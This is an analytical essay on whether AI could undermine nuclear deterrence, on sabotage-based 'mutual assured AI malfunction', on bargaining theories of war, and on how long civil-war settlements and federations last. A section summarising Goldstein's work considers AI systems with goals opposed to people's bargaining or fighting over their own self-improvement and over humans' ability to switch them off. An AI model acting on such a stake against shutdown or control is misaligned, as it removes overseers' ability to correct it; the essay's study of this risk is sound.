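Some writers fear that AI will undermine deterrence by finding weapons that states have hidden. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, warns of a "transparent ocean" in which submarines can no longer hide, AIs that can locate every mobile launcher, and a working missile shield. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that autonomous weapons might destroy command centres and nuclear weapons very quickly.

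Even if no single satellite or underwater microphone can detect a submarine reliably, AI can combine faint signals from thousands of them. If the noise in 100 sensors is independent, averaging their readings improves the signal-to-noise ratio tenfold. AI could also direct large numbers of underwater drones to follow submarines out of port, with one drone taking over from another.

The argument that submarines will stay hard to find starts with the physical limits on detecting them. Seawater absorbs radio waves and light within a short distance, so searchers rely mostly on sound, and modern submarines can be quieter than the sea around them. Storms and shipping make noise that affects many sensors at once, so combining their readings does not average it out. AI can extract more of the information in a signal, but only information that reached the sensor.

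False alarms are another obstacle. If searchers divide the oceans into a million cells and wrongly flag one empty cell in a thousand, they get about 1,000 false alarms while looking for a handful of submarines. Better AI could greatly reduce that number, so false alarms are a weaker objection than the limits of the sensors. However, decoys, which AI can also design, would raise the number again.

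Sightings of mobile launchers and submarines also go out of date. A truck carrying a missile at 40 kilometres an hour can be 20 kilometres away when a warhead arrives half an hour later. If the ground allows it to drive in any direction, it could be anywhere in an area of about 1,250 square kilometres. A slow submarine could be anywhere in some 150,000 square kilometres after a day. The attacker therefore has to follow every launcher and submarine continuously and hit them all at almost the same time, using a plan it can never fully rehearse. Small arsenals with noisy submarines or few launchers are much more exposed than large, varied ones.

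An attacker might instead block the order to fire. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that AI could strengthen cybersecurity but also create new threats to the systems that command nuclear forces. States can reduce this danger by separating those systems from other networks or by letting commanders fire if they lose contact. British missile submarines already carry sealed instructions from the prime minister in case the government is destroyed. Automatic launch would go further and make accidents or machine errors more dangerous.

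Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the think tank RAND, doubts that a sudden disarming weapon is likely. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields. New discoveries would still have to be validated and manufactured, which would give rivals time to respond. His argument is weaker if AI also shortens testing and manufacturing, and it is more about the pace of change than the detection of submarines.

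Present evidence favours the sceptics who doubt that AI can soon guarantee a clean first strike against a large arsenal, but deterrence could still fail. *Against racing to AGI* argues that as counterforce improved, nuclear powers would have to assume a higher risk of losing their weapons. The *Triple Risk* paper points out that AI is much harder to count than missiles, so rivals may disagree about who is ahead. In Schelling's game, a leader who believes that h is 1.2 attacks just as readily if that belief is wrong.

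Warning systems may improve, and hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles leave less time to respond. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) reports both as arguments for automation, but a faster response is safer only if the warning is true.

### Threatening to sabotage AI

A state that expects a rival's AI to defeat its nuclear deterrent has a reason to act before that happens. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that anyone who wants to race for superintelligence to gain a decisive military advantage must assume that it could defeat nuclear retaliation. Rivals who believe the same would see the project as a threat to their existence. They might attack data centres or chip factories while they still could, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited.

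*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes to turn this danger into a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If one state bids for AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert interference in training, then move to open cyberattacks and, if those failed, physical attacks on data centres. Since every state would expect this response, none would find a bid worthwhile. The scheme aims to preserve a balance by preventing any state from achieving victory, without requiring a settlement.

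The most obvious weakness of deterring a bid for dominance through AI is the lack of a clear threshold. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but no particular training run separates ordinary progress from a bid for dominance. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states distinguish destabilising projects from acceptable uses and make clear in advance how they would escalate. This would help more with an openly declared project to automate AI research completely than with one that gets there gradually.

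Detection is difficult even if everyone agrees on the line. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance each year that a rival is crossing it, and that spies notice 90 per cent of real attempts but raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of other years. Only about 27 per cent of alarms would then be real. To address this, the proposal recommends more transparency, including inspections by AI systems that could check a project without revealing its secrets. Such inspections could make detection considerably more reliable, but rivals would have to cooperate on the technology they most want to hide.

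Sabotaging a rival's AI project could also lead to war. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people, and preparing cyberattacks that could disable a project without missiles. Both measures would make a limited attack less harmful, but they might also make one more tempting, and the victim would still have to judge whether more attacks were coming.

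Mazarr argues that the threat is not credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Disabling one leading project might take far fewer attacks, but this would be difficult if the developer had spread its work over many sites. He adds that a state might reach superintelligence first and use it to block the attack, which gives each side a reason to hurry.

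His deepest objection is that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. The Cold War stayed relatively safe because neither side could gain by striking first and both could retaliate. Under MAIM, states must instead stay ready to strike first, on uncertain evidence. The comparison is not entirely fair, because a state whose data centres have been attacked could still sabotage its attacker's, and that prospect might restrain both. But a state has to sabotage a rival's project before that project succeeds, so waiting becomes more dangerous as the projects advance, whereas a leader with a secure nuclear arsenal can wait and still retaliate.

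Mazarr prefers formal promises between states not to attack each other's AI projects, better intelligence, enough investment to avoid falling far behind, and data centres that can survive an attack. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers using devices attached to AI chips to enforce agreed limits on how the chips are used. One possible guarantee it describes is that a state's AI work will not undermine its rivals' nuclear deterrents, even if it makes that state much more powerful in other ways. Shares of the world economy could then shift a long way without any state gaining the ability to disarm the others, but the guarantee would have to cover research whose military uses nobody can fully predict.

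## Why rivals fight when a settlement would pay both

War and sabotage destroy things that rivals could have shared if they had settled beforehand. Yet rivals often fail to settle, and whatever prevents small bargains between them may also prevent the comprehensive settlement that could end a balance of power.

### The bargaining range

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) treats war as a costly lottery. Two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1, such as a territory. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p, and the war costs them cA and cB. On average, war is therefore worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B.

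Suppose they could instead divide the prize peacefully, with A taking x and B taking the rest. A prefers this to war if x is more than p − cA. B prefers it if 1 − x is more than 1 − p − cB, which means that x must be less than p + cB. Both sides therefore prefer peace if A's share is between

p − cA and p + cB

The bargaining range, the set of divisions that both sides prefer to war, is as wide as their costs of fighting added together. If p, A's chance of winning, is 0.7 and each side's cost is 0.1, war is worth 0.6 to A and 0.2 to B. Any division that gives A between 0.6 and 0.8 leaves both better off than war would. An equal split would not keep the peace, because A could expect more by fighting.

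Even a side that is almost certain to win has a reason to negotiate. If p is 0.99, war is worth 0.89 to A, so A would rather accept a settlement that gives it 0.95 than fight. B expects to lose 0.09 by fighting, so it would rather settle and keep the other 0.05.

Fearon gives three reasons why rational states might still fight. They may have private information that they cannot credibly share, the stakes may be impossible to divide, or one side may be unable to commit itself to the deal.

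### Bluffing about strength

Suppose A thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war and B thinks its own chance is 60 per cent. If each side expects to lose the equivalent of 10 per cent of the disputed prize by fighting, A wants at least 60 per cent of the prize in a settlement and B wants at least 50 per cent, so no division satisfies both. The bargaining range disappears when the two sides' combined overconfidence (here 30 points, because their estimates add up to 130 per cent) is greater than their combined losses from fighting (20 points).

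Rivals who disagree about their chances in a war could correct their estimates by showing each other their evidence, but they may have good reasons not to. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win and refused to make real concessions. Japan's chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty. According to Fearon, Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much its little-tested army had improved. Russia would not have believed Japan if it had claimed this without proof, and Japan would have been less likely to win if it had explained its plans.

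Rivals can also agree on the odds but not know how much the other side minds a war. Suppose p is 0.7 and A makes a single, final demand. A thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that B counts the harm from war as 0.2 and a 20 per cent chance that B counts it as only 0.1. B would accept a demand for 0.8 in either case. If A demands 0.9, it has an 80 per cent chance of getting it and a 20 per cent chance of a war worth 0.6 to A. That averages 0.84, so A does better by making the larger demand and risking war.

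B could say it would fight, but it would say so however much harm it expected from a war. In July 1914, Germany's foreign secretary expected "some blustering" from St Petersburg, and Russian warnings did little to change minds in Berlin. To be believed, a state has to do something it would not do if it were bluffing, such as mobilising its army, which can itself make war more likely.

*War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why a particular dispute ended in war is like explaining why a coin landed heads. If this is right, a balance of power carries some risk of war each year even when nobody's strength is changing.

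Powell (2006) points out in *War as a Commitment Problem* that private information explains why wars start better than why they last. After a few years of civil war, both sides usually know each other's strength and tactics, yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. Private information also has difficulty explaining the Second World War. In the standard models, a state that knew exactly what its rival wanted would always concede enough to avoid war. But Britain became less willing to make concessions as it learned more about Hitler's aims. Britain had repeatedly refused to come to terms before Hitler attacked it in the summer of 1940, so doubt about its resolve was probably not his reason for fighting.

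### Stakes that cannot be divided

Fearon thinks that a prize rivals cannot divide is a possible cause of war but seldom the real one, because one side can usually take the prize and compensate the other with money or concessions elsewhere. The Spanish throne, for example, could not easily be shared, and the Franco-Prussian War of 1870 grew out of a dispute over which prince would take it.

Powell argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. If only one side can have the prize, both would still prefer a lottery with the same odds as a war, here 70 per cent for A and 30 per cent for B, to fighting. But if B loses the draw, it has nothing, while a war would still be worth 0.2 to it on average, so it has a reason to fight anyway. A would have an even stronger reason if it lost. The lottery works only if something forces the loser to accept the result.

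### When one side is getting stronger

A promise is also hard to keep when power is shifting. Suppose the prize yields 1 in every period, and a unit received in the next period is worth d units today. If d is 0.9, an endless stream of 1 per period is worth 10. War decides who owns the stream for ever, at a one-off cost to each side. A makes the offers, and B accepts them or fights. A is the rising side, so its chance of winning a war increases from p1 now to p2 from the next period on.

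Suppose A's chance of winning a war is 0.4 now (p1) and will be 0.8 later (p2), and war costs each side 1. The prize is worth 1 per period, or 10 in total when each period counts for 0.9 as much as the one before. If they fight now, B gets 5 on average (60 per cent of 10, less the cost) and A gets 3. Both would do better if A took only 0.4 in every period, which would give B 6 and A 4. But after A has grown stronger, a war would be worth only 1 to B, so A could demand 0.9 in every period and leave B with 0.1, a stream also worth 1. B can foresee this. Even if A gives it everything in the first period, waiting is worth only 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 to B, less than the 5 it expects from fighting, so B attacks now.

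In general, A's later demand is p2 + cB(1 − d), which leaves B with what it could get by fighting. B therefore compares two amounts:

- **Attacking now:** (1 − p1)/(1 − d) − cB
- **Waiting, at best:** 1 + d[(1 − p2)/(1 − d) − cB]

Multiplying both by 1 − d and simplifying shows that B attacks if

d·p2 − p1 > cB(1 − d)²

This is Fearon's condition. With d at 0.9 and p1 at 0.4, a rise to 0.5 causes war unless cB is more than 5, half the value of the whole stream. The threshold is also 5 for a rise to 0.8. Once cB reaches 2, A can already take everything in later periods, so B chooses between 1 for waiting and 6 − cB for attacking. The formula wrongly gives 32 for this case because it does not cap A's demand at the whole prize. If war would cost B more than 5, no rise in A's power makes B attack.

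An outside enforcer, such as a third party that guarantees the peace after a civil war, could solve the problem by punishing A for breaking its promise.

### The Thucydides trap

A preventive war is a war to stop a rival from becoming stronger. The danger of such a war is often called the Thucydides trap, after the Greek historian's view that the growth of Athenian power, and Sparta's fear of it, made the Peloponnesian War inevitable.

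In Fearon's model, a declining state, B, attacks a rising state, A, because it fears the terms it would have to accept once A is stronger, even if A would never attack. German leaders in 1914 worried about Russia's growing army partly for this reason. A stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans and endangered Austria-Hungary without starting a war. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint, but nobody could have held it to that promise.

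Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Even if Taylor was right, his claim does not show how often a rise in power leads to war, because it leaves out the rises that passed peacefully, such as the United States overtaking Britain around 1900. Fearon doubts that fear of Russia's growth was enough to cause the First World War, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. He thinks the fear made them more willing to risk war.

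The speed of the rise matters as well as its size. In the example, war follows when A's chance jumps from 0.4 to 0.8 in one period. If it rises by 0.05 in each of eight periods instead, B never has enough reason to attack, because each step weakens B only slightly and A can compensate B along the way. A rising state can also reduce the danger by giving up some of its new strength. In classical European diplomacy, states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains.

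### How large a shift is too large?

Powell found a more general condition under which rivals fight. The bargaining surplus is what remains of the total after each side receives as much as it could secure by fighting. If the amount the rising side could secure by fighting grows by more than this surplus in a single period, after discounting, it cannot credibly promise enough to keep the peace.

In the example, A can secure 3 now and B can secure 5, which leaves a surplus of 2. If A's chance rises to 0.8, it can secure 7 in the next period, worth 6.3 today. That is an increase of 3.3, so war follows whoever makes the offers. If A's chance rises only to 0.5, the increase is 0.6 and peace is possible, but it depends on who sets the later terms:

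| A's later chance of winning | Value to B of attacking now | Most B can get by waiting if A makes the later offers | Most B can get by waiting if B makes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 5 | 5.05 | 6.85 |
| 0.50 | 5 | 4.6 | 6.4 |
| 0.60 | 5 | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| 0.80 | 5 | 1.9 | 3.7 |

If A makes the later offers, it keeps the whole surplus, and a rise of about 6 percentage points is enough to cause war. If B makes them, the rise has to be about 26 points.

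Powell shows that two other dangers work in the same way. If striking first brings a large advantage, a state that keeps negotiating gives that advantage to its rival, which amounts to a sudden shift in power. Giving up territory can have the same effect. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, and the Winter War followed. According to Fearon, one of the main reasons for the refusal was that the Finns expected Stalin to use the islands to press for more.

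All of this assumes that war settles the matter permanently. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that the theory does not explain how fighting could solve a commitment problem without destroying one side completely. Germany, for example, lost the First World War and started the Second 21 years later. A declining state has less to gain from a preventive war that only delays its rival's rise, so the argument for such a war is strongest when the winner could make its victory last.

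### The cost of staying armed

War can also look attractive when neither side's strength is changing, because deterrence costs money every year. Suppose two equal states each produce half of total output and spend a tenth of the total on weapons, leaving each with 0.4 to consume per period. If a war would permanently destroy 15 per cent of the total, but the winner would take the rest and no longer need an army, a state with an even chance of winning would average 0.425 per period. Very patient states would prefer war to armed peace, although a settlement that let both disarm would give each 0.5.

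Powell gives the example of President Eisenhower, who wrote to his secretary of state in 1953 that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. He thought the country would then have to consider whether to start the war at the best moment. The United States never started that war, and the cost of deterrence looks like a weak reason for war today. World military spending has recently been below 3 per cent of output, while a nuclear war would destroy far more. But an arms race that took a much larger share of output would strengthen the case both for a settlement and for war.

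### Higher stakes and stronger weapons

As in deterrence, higher stakes and more destructive weapons have opposite effects in the basic bargaining model. Fearon measures the costs of war relative to the value of the prize, so raising the stakes lowers those relative costs. If the prize doubles in value and the damage stays the same, costs of 0.1 for each side fall to 0.05, and the bargaining range shrinks from 0.6–0.8 to 0.65–0.75. If weapons then become four times as destructive, the costs rise to 0.2 and the range widens to 0.5–0.9.

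A wider range of acceptable deals does not help rivals keep their promises. An invention can also make war more destructive while shifting power faster. Suppose that p1 is 0.4, p2 is 0.45 and war costs B 1, so that B prefers to wait. A new weapon then raises p2 to 0.5. B attacks if the weapon also raises the cost of war to 2, but still waits if the cost rises to 6. The result depends on which effect is larger, which the theory does not determine.

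Promises can be even harder to trust when the winner keeps the prize forever. If the two sides care more about the future, so that d is 0.99 instead of 0.9, the same stream is worth 100. If each side loses 10 by fighting, which is still a tenth of the whole, a rise of about half a percentage point in A's chance of winning is now enough to cause war when A makes the later offers, but it still takes about 20 points when B makes them. Rivals who expect the winner to control the distant future therefore have much more to fear from a small shift in power, but only if the stronger side will be able to dictate the terms.

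### Leaders and rivals with other aims

The basic model treats each state as a single agent, but a war that is bad for a state can be good for its leaders. Powell models a government that takes most of the state's wealth while it holds office. Suppose the government takes 80 per cent and the opposition gets 20, and they swap places if the government falls. The government has a 50 per cent chance of staying in power after a peaceful deal and 90 per cent after a victory. The state has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war that would destroy a tenth of the prize.

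The state as a whole should accept any settlement that gives it more than 0.63 of the prize, and its rival would concede up to 0.73. But the government expects to keep only half of a peaceful gain, compared with 74 per cent of the spoils of victory. It would need 0.93 of the prize to prefer peace, which is more than the rival would concede, so there is no deal. Both factions could gain if the opposition promised to share the benefits of peace, but the government has no reason to believe it would keep that promise once in office.

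Some rivals might also value each other's losses for their own sake. Suppose A counts each unit that B loses as worth s units of its own gain, and B counts A's losses in the same way at t units. Adding these terms to the original comparison changes the bargaining range to

p − (cA − s·cB)/(1 + s) to p + (cB − t·cA)/(1 + t)

The upper limit is above the lower one only if s × t is less than 1, where s and t are the weights the two sides give to each other's losses relative to their own gains. With p at 0.7 and costs of 0.1 for each side, the range of possible deals is 0.6–0.8 if both weights are zero. It shrinks to about 0.67–0.73 if both are one half, and to a single point if both are 1. If both are higher than 1, no deal is possible.

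If only A is spiteful, t is 0 and there is still a range of settlements both would accept, unless A would demand more than the whole prize. This is because B will make concessions to avoid a war. Spite therefore has to be strong and usually mutual to rule out a settlement. Wanting a rival to be weak for one's own safety is different from spite, because a reliable guarantee of safety would satisfy that wish.

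### Humans and AI systems

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the bargaining model to possible conflict between people and AI systems. He considers systems that can reason strategically, have goals that conflict with human ones and are roughly as powerful as people. Much weaker systems would pose little danger, and much stronger ones would have little reason to bargain.

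He expects the two sides to disagree about who would win. Scores on AI tests do not translate into a chance of victory, and there has been no war of this kind to learn from. The two sides could still reach a deal if they were equally unsure. But people and AI systems may analyse the same evidence differently, and people may be overconfident because they do not think of AI systems as agents.

Power might also shift quickly. AI systems improve as developers use more data and computing power, some abilities appear suddenly, and AI may speed up its own development. The sudden jumps are weaker evidence than they seem, because a test that gives no credit for partly correct answers can make steady progress look abrupt. Goldstein's point about self-improvement is stronger. If people and AI systems bargain over whether the systems may improve themselves, or whether people may switch them off, any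 concession changes the power of the side that makes it.

A war between humans and an AI system might be hard to limit. Rivals often keep a war limited by relying on focal points, obvious stopping places that each expects the other to recognise, such as a coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. An AI system might have no territory or civilians that humans could spare in return for its sparing theirs, and its data centres might be inside human cities.

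Goldstein suggests measuring AI systems' capabilities better and limiting how fast they improve. He also considers giving them property rights, a place in democratic institutions or even their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica. Some of these remedies work against each other. Property and territory would give AI systems more to lose in a war, but also more power to fight one. The states developing AI would have to agree on any limits to improvement, and they would have trouble trusting each other's promises for the reasons Fearon and Powell describe. Goldstein's two-sided model also leaves out the possibly more likely case in which different AI systems support different human rivals.

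## How long negotiated settlements and federations have lasted

Most of the evidence on whether armed rivals can make a binding settlement comes from civil wars. States that make peace usually keep their armies, but the sides in a civil war normally have to merge or disband theirs under one government. Rival powers would have to do something close to this to end a balance of power for good.

*The Consequences of Negotiated Settlements in Civil Wars, 1945–1993* (Licklider, 1995) tested an argument by Harrison Wagner against 91 civil wars. Wagner expected peace to last longer after victories than after settlements, because defeat destroys the loser's organisation, while each partner in a power-sharing government can still go back to war. Licklider found that peace generally did last longer after victories, but only in wars over identity, such as ethnicity or religion. In those wars, genocide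 was also more common after victories than after settlements.

### The danger of disarming

In *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997), the political scientist Barbara Walter asked why so few settlements are ever put into practice. She studied 41 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990. The two sides held serious talks in 17 of them and drafted at least a ceasefire in 16 of those. But only eight wars ended in a settlement that kept the peace for five years, her test of success.

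Her explanation is a form of the commitment problem. The two sides could often agree on terms but could not safely carry them out. However gradually they disarm, each side eventually becomes unable to defend itself, and its opponent only has to wait until then. A side may reject a plan that carries even a 5 per cent risk of annihilation. During the war in Rhodesia, the rebel leader Robert Mugabe said he would rather control the army and let the white leader, Ian Smith, have every seat in parliament than win a majority and leave Smith the army.

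An outside power can protect both sides while they disarm. Among the 17 wars with serious talks, the results were:

| | Settlement lasted five years | One side eventually won |
|---|---|---|
| Outside power guaranteed the settlement | 6 | 0 |
| No outside guarantee | 2 | 9 |

If guarantees made no difference, the chance of all six guaranteed settlements being among the eight successes would be only about 0.2 per cent. The two settlements that lasted without a guarantee, in Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970, also fit the theory, because neither war had two organised partisan armies that needed to disband.

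This result is weaker than it looks, because Walter counted a very large foreign force as a guarantee if it brought peace. The two strongest guarantees, both in Lebanon, were therefore almost bound to succeed. Without them, all four remaining guarantees succeeded, which would still happen by chance only about 1 per cent of the time. Outside powers may also prefer to guarantee the settlements that already look most likely to hold.

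Promises alone seem to work less well than troops. *External Intervention in Civil Wars* (2022), a thesis from King's College London, found that promising a guarantee was less effective than deploying forces with a mandate to intervene. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons left on its territory in return for security assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain. Nobody sent troops to back the assurances, and Russia seized Crimea 20 years later.

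The weakest guarantee in Walter's study was only the word of the Ethiopian emperor, Haile Selassie, who promised in 1972 that southern Sudanese rebels would be safe if they returned home. That year's peace agreement also gave the South its own regional government and divided the army's southern command equally between northerners and southerners. Walter noticed that settlements needed less outside protection when each side kept more of its own strength. In her later book, *Committing to Peace*, she extended her data to 1992 and concluded that rivals carry out a settlement when they have both outside protection during disarmament and a guaranteed share of the first postwar government.

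Matthew Hoddie and Caroline Hartzell reached a similar conclusion after studying 16 peace agreements signed between 1980 and 1996. They found that peace had the best prospects where the parties fully kept their promises to share control of the armed forces (reported in Toft 2010, *Ending Civil Wars*). This may be partly because rivals who already trust each other are more likely to keep such promises.

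### Do victories last longer?

Monica Duffy Toft's own study is the best-known case for victory. She used civil wars fought since 1940 that killed an average of at least 1,000 people a year in battle. Joakim Kreutz, who compiles data on how conflicts end for Uppsala University's conflict data programme, used a much lower threshold of 25 deaths a year. Kreutz (2015), in *Civil War Outcomes and a Durable Peace*, counted 357 endings between 1946 and 2012. Both found that victories were followed by renewed fighting least often:

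| How the war ended | War recurred (Toft) | Fighting resumed within ten years (Kreutz) |
|---|---|---|
| Victory | 12% | 39% |
| Peace agreement | 22% | 52% |
| Ceasefire | 31% | 53% |
| No clear outcome | – | 69% |

Much of the difference between the columns comes from the definitions. In the Uppsala data, a conflict ends when a year of fighting is followed by one with fewer than 25 battle deaths, and it resumes when deaths reach that number again. This low threshold includes small relapses that Toft would not count as war. It also treats some pauses as endings even though violence continued. For example, the codebook for the 2021 version (Kreutz 2021) lists the Algerian rebel group GIA as having stopped in 2003, although it carried out occasional attacks for two more years.

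In Toft's data, war recurred after 17 per cent of government victories but only 6 per cent of rebel ones. Her recurrence rate for settlements rests on five failures out of 23. If two of those five had held, the rate would have been 13 per cent, about the same as for victories. Two of the five failures were in Lebanon and Sudan, where Walter had counted successes. Sudan's 1972 agreement lasted 11 years before war returned, so a five-year test counts it as a success.

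Comparing these rates may be unfair to settlements, which usually end harder wars. Kreutz found that wars ending in victory had lasted about six months on average, while those ending in an agreement had lasted almost five years. Many of the victories were over coups or small rebellions. Long wars leave more destruction, more refugees and more people whose living depends on fighting.

An invented example shows how this could produce the whole gap. Suppose that peace lasts ten years after 65 per cent of short wars and 45 per cent of long ones, however they end. If 80 per cent of victories but 15 per cent of agreements follow short wars, peace will last ten years after 61 per cent of victories and 48 per cent of agreements. Those are the rates Kreutz found, even though victory has no effect in the example.

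Researchers try to correct for this by comparing wars that are alike in other ways. Toft controlled for whether a war was about identity or territory, how many people died and how quickly they died. A settlement still raised the chance of another war by 27 percentage points compared with other endings. Controlling for the length of the war did not change this, which suggests that length does not explain the whole difference. Controlling for national income weakened the result, although income figures were missing for more than half the cases. Statistical controls are also of limited use when there are few cases to compare, and Kreutz found only nine victories in wars that had lasted five years or more.

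Studies of wars that ended after the Cold War disagree about whether settlements keep the peace as well as victories do. Caplan and Hoeffler (2017), in *Why Peace Endures*, analysed 205 periods of peace since 1990 and found some indication that settlements break down more often than victories, though they had difficulty explaining statistically why peace lasts. Gromes (2025), in the book *Sustaining Peace After Civil War*, followed 48 wars that ended between 1990 and 2009, each with at least 1,000 deaths, up to 2012. He found that agreements preserved peace just as well as victories, and that only ceasefires did worse than agreements. The comparison with victories first appeared in an article, *Preventing Civil War Recurrence* (Gromes and Ranft 2021), so the book is not an independent test of it. *Beyond Victory and Peace*, a conference paper from April 2026, revisits the question by dividing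 endings into finer types.

The advantage of victory over compromise is well supported in data going back to the 1940s but uncertain since 1990. Gromes also tested whether peace lasts when each side's political gains match its military strength, as the bargaining model suggests. Mismatches explained some of the relapses into war, but not most of the disagreement over whether victory or compromise brings longer peace.

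None of these studies follows peace long enough to show whether it is permanent. If the risk were constant, Kreutz's figures would imply about a 5 per cent chance of renewed fighting each year after a victory and 7 per cent after an agreement. At those rates, fewer than one in a hundred of either kind of peace would last a century. The risk probably falls as a peace gets older, but a study that follows some wars for only three years cannot show how far. Some federations have lasted much longer, so they give a better idea.

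### Why states give up their independence

In *Federalism* (1964), the political scientist William Riker described a federation as a bargain between politicians. Those who offer it want to control more territory, usually to meet a military threat or to prepare for expansion, but cannot or do not want to conquer it. Those who accept give up some independence in return for protection or a share of the gains. Riker argued that these conditions were present whenever a federation formed. For example, Canada united in 1867, when its leaders had just watched the United States raise one of the world's largest armies.

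The West Indies Federation, formed by ten British territories in 1958, had no comparable enemy to hold it together. Jamaicans voted to leave in 1961 and the federation dissolved the next year. But a broad enough definition of threat makes Riker's theory hard to refute. Australia's colonies federated in 1901 with no hostile army nearby, and their worries about German and Japanese ambitions in the Pacific seem a weak reason for union. Many threatened states have also formed ordinary alliances instead, so a threat is not enough by itself to produce a federation.

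A worldwide settlement would have no foreign enemy, but its members might still unite because they fear each other. Daniel Deudney found this motive in the early United States. In *The Philadelphian System* (1995), he described the union as a way to avoid both war between the states and rule by a central despot. The founders expected thirteen separate republics to end up like Europe, with standing armies, frequent wars and governments strong enough to oppress their own people. They wanted a central authority that could restrain the states, but that the states and their armed citizens could also restrain.

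### The United States, 1787 to 1865

The first American union was too weak to do this. Under the Articles of Confederation, which took effect in 1781, Congress could declare war but had to ask the states for soldiers and money. When indebted farmers rebelled in Massachusetts in 1786, the state relied on a militia that wealthy citizens had paid for.

The Constitution drafted in 1787 allowed Congress to tax, call out the state militias and raise an army, which it could fund for no more than two years at a time. The states gave up the right to keep regular troops in peacetime without Congress's consent, but they kept their militias and appointed the militia officers, so joining did not leave any state defenceless. The federal army had fewer than 1,000 men in 1789, so the states had little reason to fear the moment of weakness that Walter found dangerous in civil wars.

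The founders did not settle whether a state could leave the union. The Articles of Confederation had called the union perpetual, but the Constitution had no provision on secession. In 1832 South Carolina declared federal tariffs void within its borders. Congress authorised the president to use force and also lowered the tariffs, which ended the crisis without deciding whether a state could leave.

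Slavery made the question impossible to avoid. Slave and free states had equal numbers of senators until California joined as a free state in 1850, and the free states' population was growing faster. Abraham Lincoln won the presidency in 1860 without any electoral votes from the states that then seceded. He promised not to interfere with slavery where it already existed, but he could not bind later presidents or a growing free-state majority to that promise.

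Eleven states had seceded by June 1861. The federal army had only about 16,000 men, most of them in the West, so after the attack on Fort Sumter in April Lincoln asked the states for 75,000 militiamen. Four of the eleven seceded after that request. Both sides built their armies largely from state regiments, so the forces meant to protect the states from central tyranny also made a large civil war possible.

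The war killed more than 600,000 soldiers and ended in a Northern victory. In 1869 the Supreme Court ruled that no state could leave on its own, but the war had already decided the question. The original bargain had lasted 72 years before the war. The union has had no civil war since 1865, and it is hard to say how much of that longer peace comes from the settlement of 1787 and how much from the victory.

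### Switzerland, 1847 to 1848

Switzerland settled the same question with far less bloodshed. Under a treaty of 1815, its 22 cantons kept their own troops and contributed contingents to a common army. In 1845, after armed radicals attacked it, Lucerne formed a defensive league, the Sonderbund, with six other Catholic cantons. A majority in the Diet, the assembly of the cantons, voted in July 1847 that the league violated the treaty and had to dissolve.

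The league refused, and in November the Diet sent an army of about 100,000 men under General Guillaume-Henri Dufour. The league's seven cantons had less than a fifth of the Swiss population. They surrendered one after another, and the war ended in less than four weeks, with about a hundred dead. Austria and France sympathised with the league, but it lost before they could intervene, and they soon had revolutions to deal with.

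The Swiss constitution of 1848 banned political alliances between cantons. It forbade the federal government to keep a standing army and limited each canton to 300 permanent troops unless the federal government allowed more. In wartime the army would still consist mostly of cantonal contingents, now under federal command. The defeated cantons kept their own governments and had the same representation as the others in the upper house of parliament.

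This is difficult to classify as either a victory or a settlement. The winners established by force that cantons could not form a separate military bloc, then gave the losers terms they could accept. Studies that sort wars into one category or the other miss this combination, although Kreutz offers some evidence for it. When victors brought former rebels into government, peace lasted at least five years in 73 per cent of cases, almost the same as the 75 per cent after peace agreements that brought rebels into government.

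### Yugoslavia

Yugoslavia also divided its military power. After the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, it set up a Territorial Defence force in each republic alongside the federal Yugoslav People's Army. This made the country harder to invade, but it gave the republics the beginnings of their own armies. The 1974 constitution mentioned a right to secede but gave no procedure for using it.

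These arrangements held while Josip Broz Tito was alive and the Soviet threat seemed real. Tito died in 1980, and the threat had largely gone by 1990. By then Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milošević, had gained control of four of the eight votes in the collective presidency that commanded the army. In 1990 the army confiscated many of the Territorial Defence weapons in Slovenia and Croatia, which convinced many people there that the army no longer served all the republics.

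The Yugoslav federation had lasted 46 years when Slovenia and Croatia declared independence in June 1991. Slovenia had hidden some weapons and rebuilt its force, and the federal army withdrew from Slovenia after ten days of fighting. Much longer wars followed in Croatia and Bosnia.

The Swiss cantons and American states also had troops of their own, so divided forces alone cannot explain Yugoslavia's collapse. The greater difference is that Yugoslavia had no majority that was both willing to enforce the union and acceptable to the other members. One bloc held half the votes in the presidency, and the other republics saw enforcement as Serbian conquest.

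### The European Union

The members of the European Union have pooled control of trade, competition policy and, in many cases, money, but not of their armies. Six of them came close to pooling their armies in 1952, when they signed a treaty for a European Defence Community, but the French parliament rejected it in 1954. West Germany instead rearmed within NATO, an alliance led by the United States.

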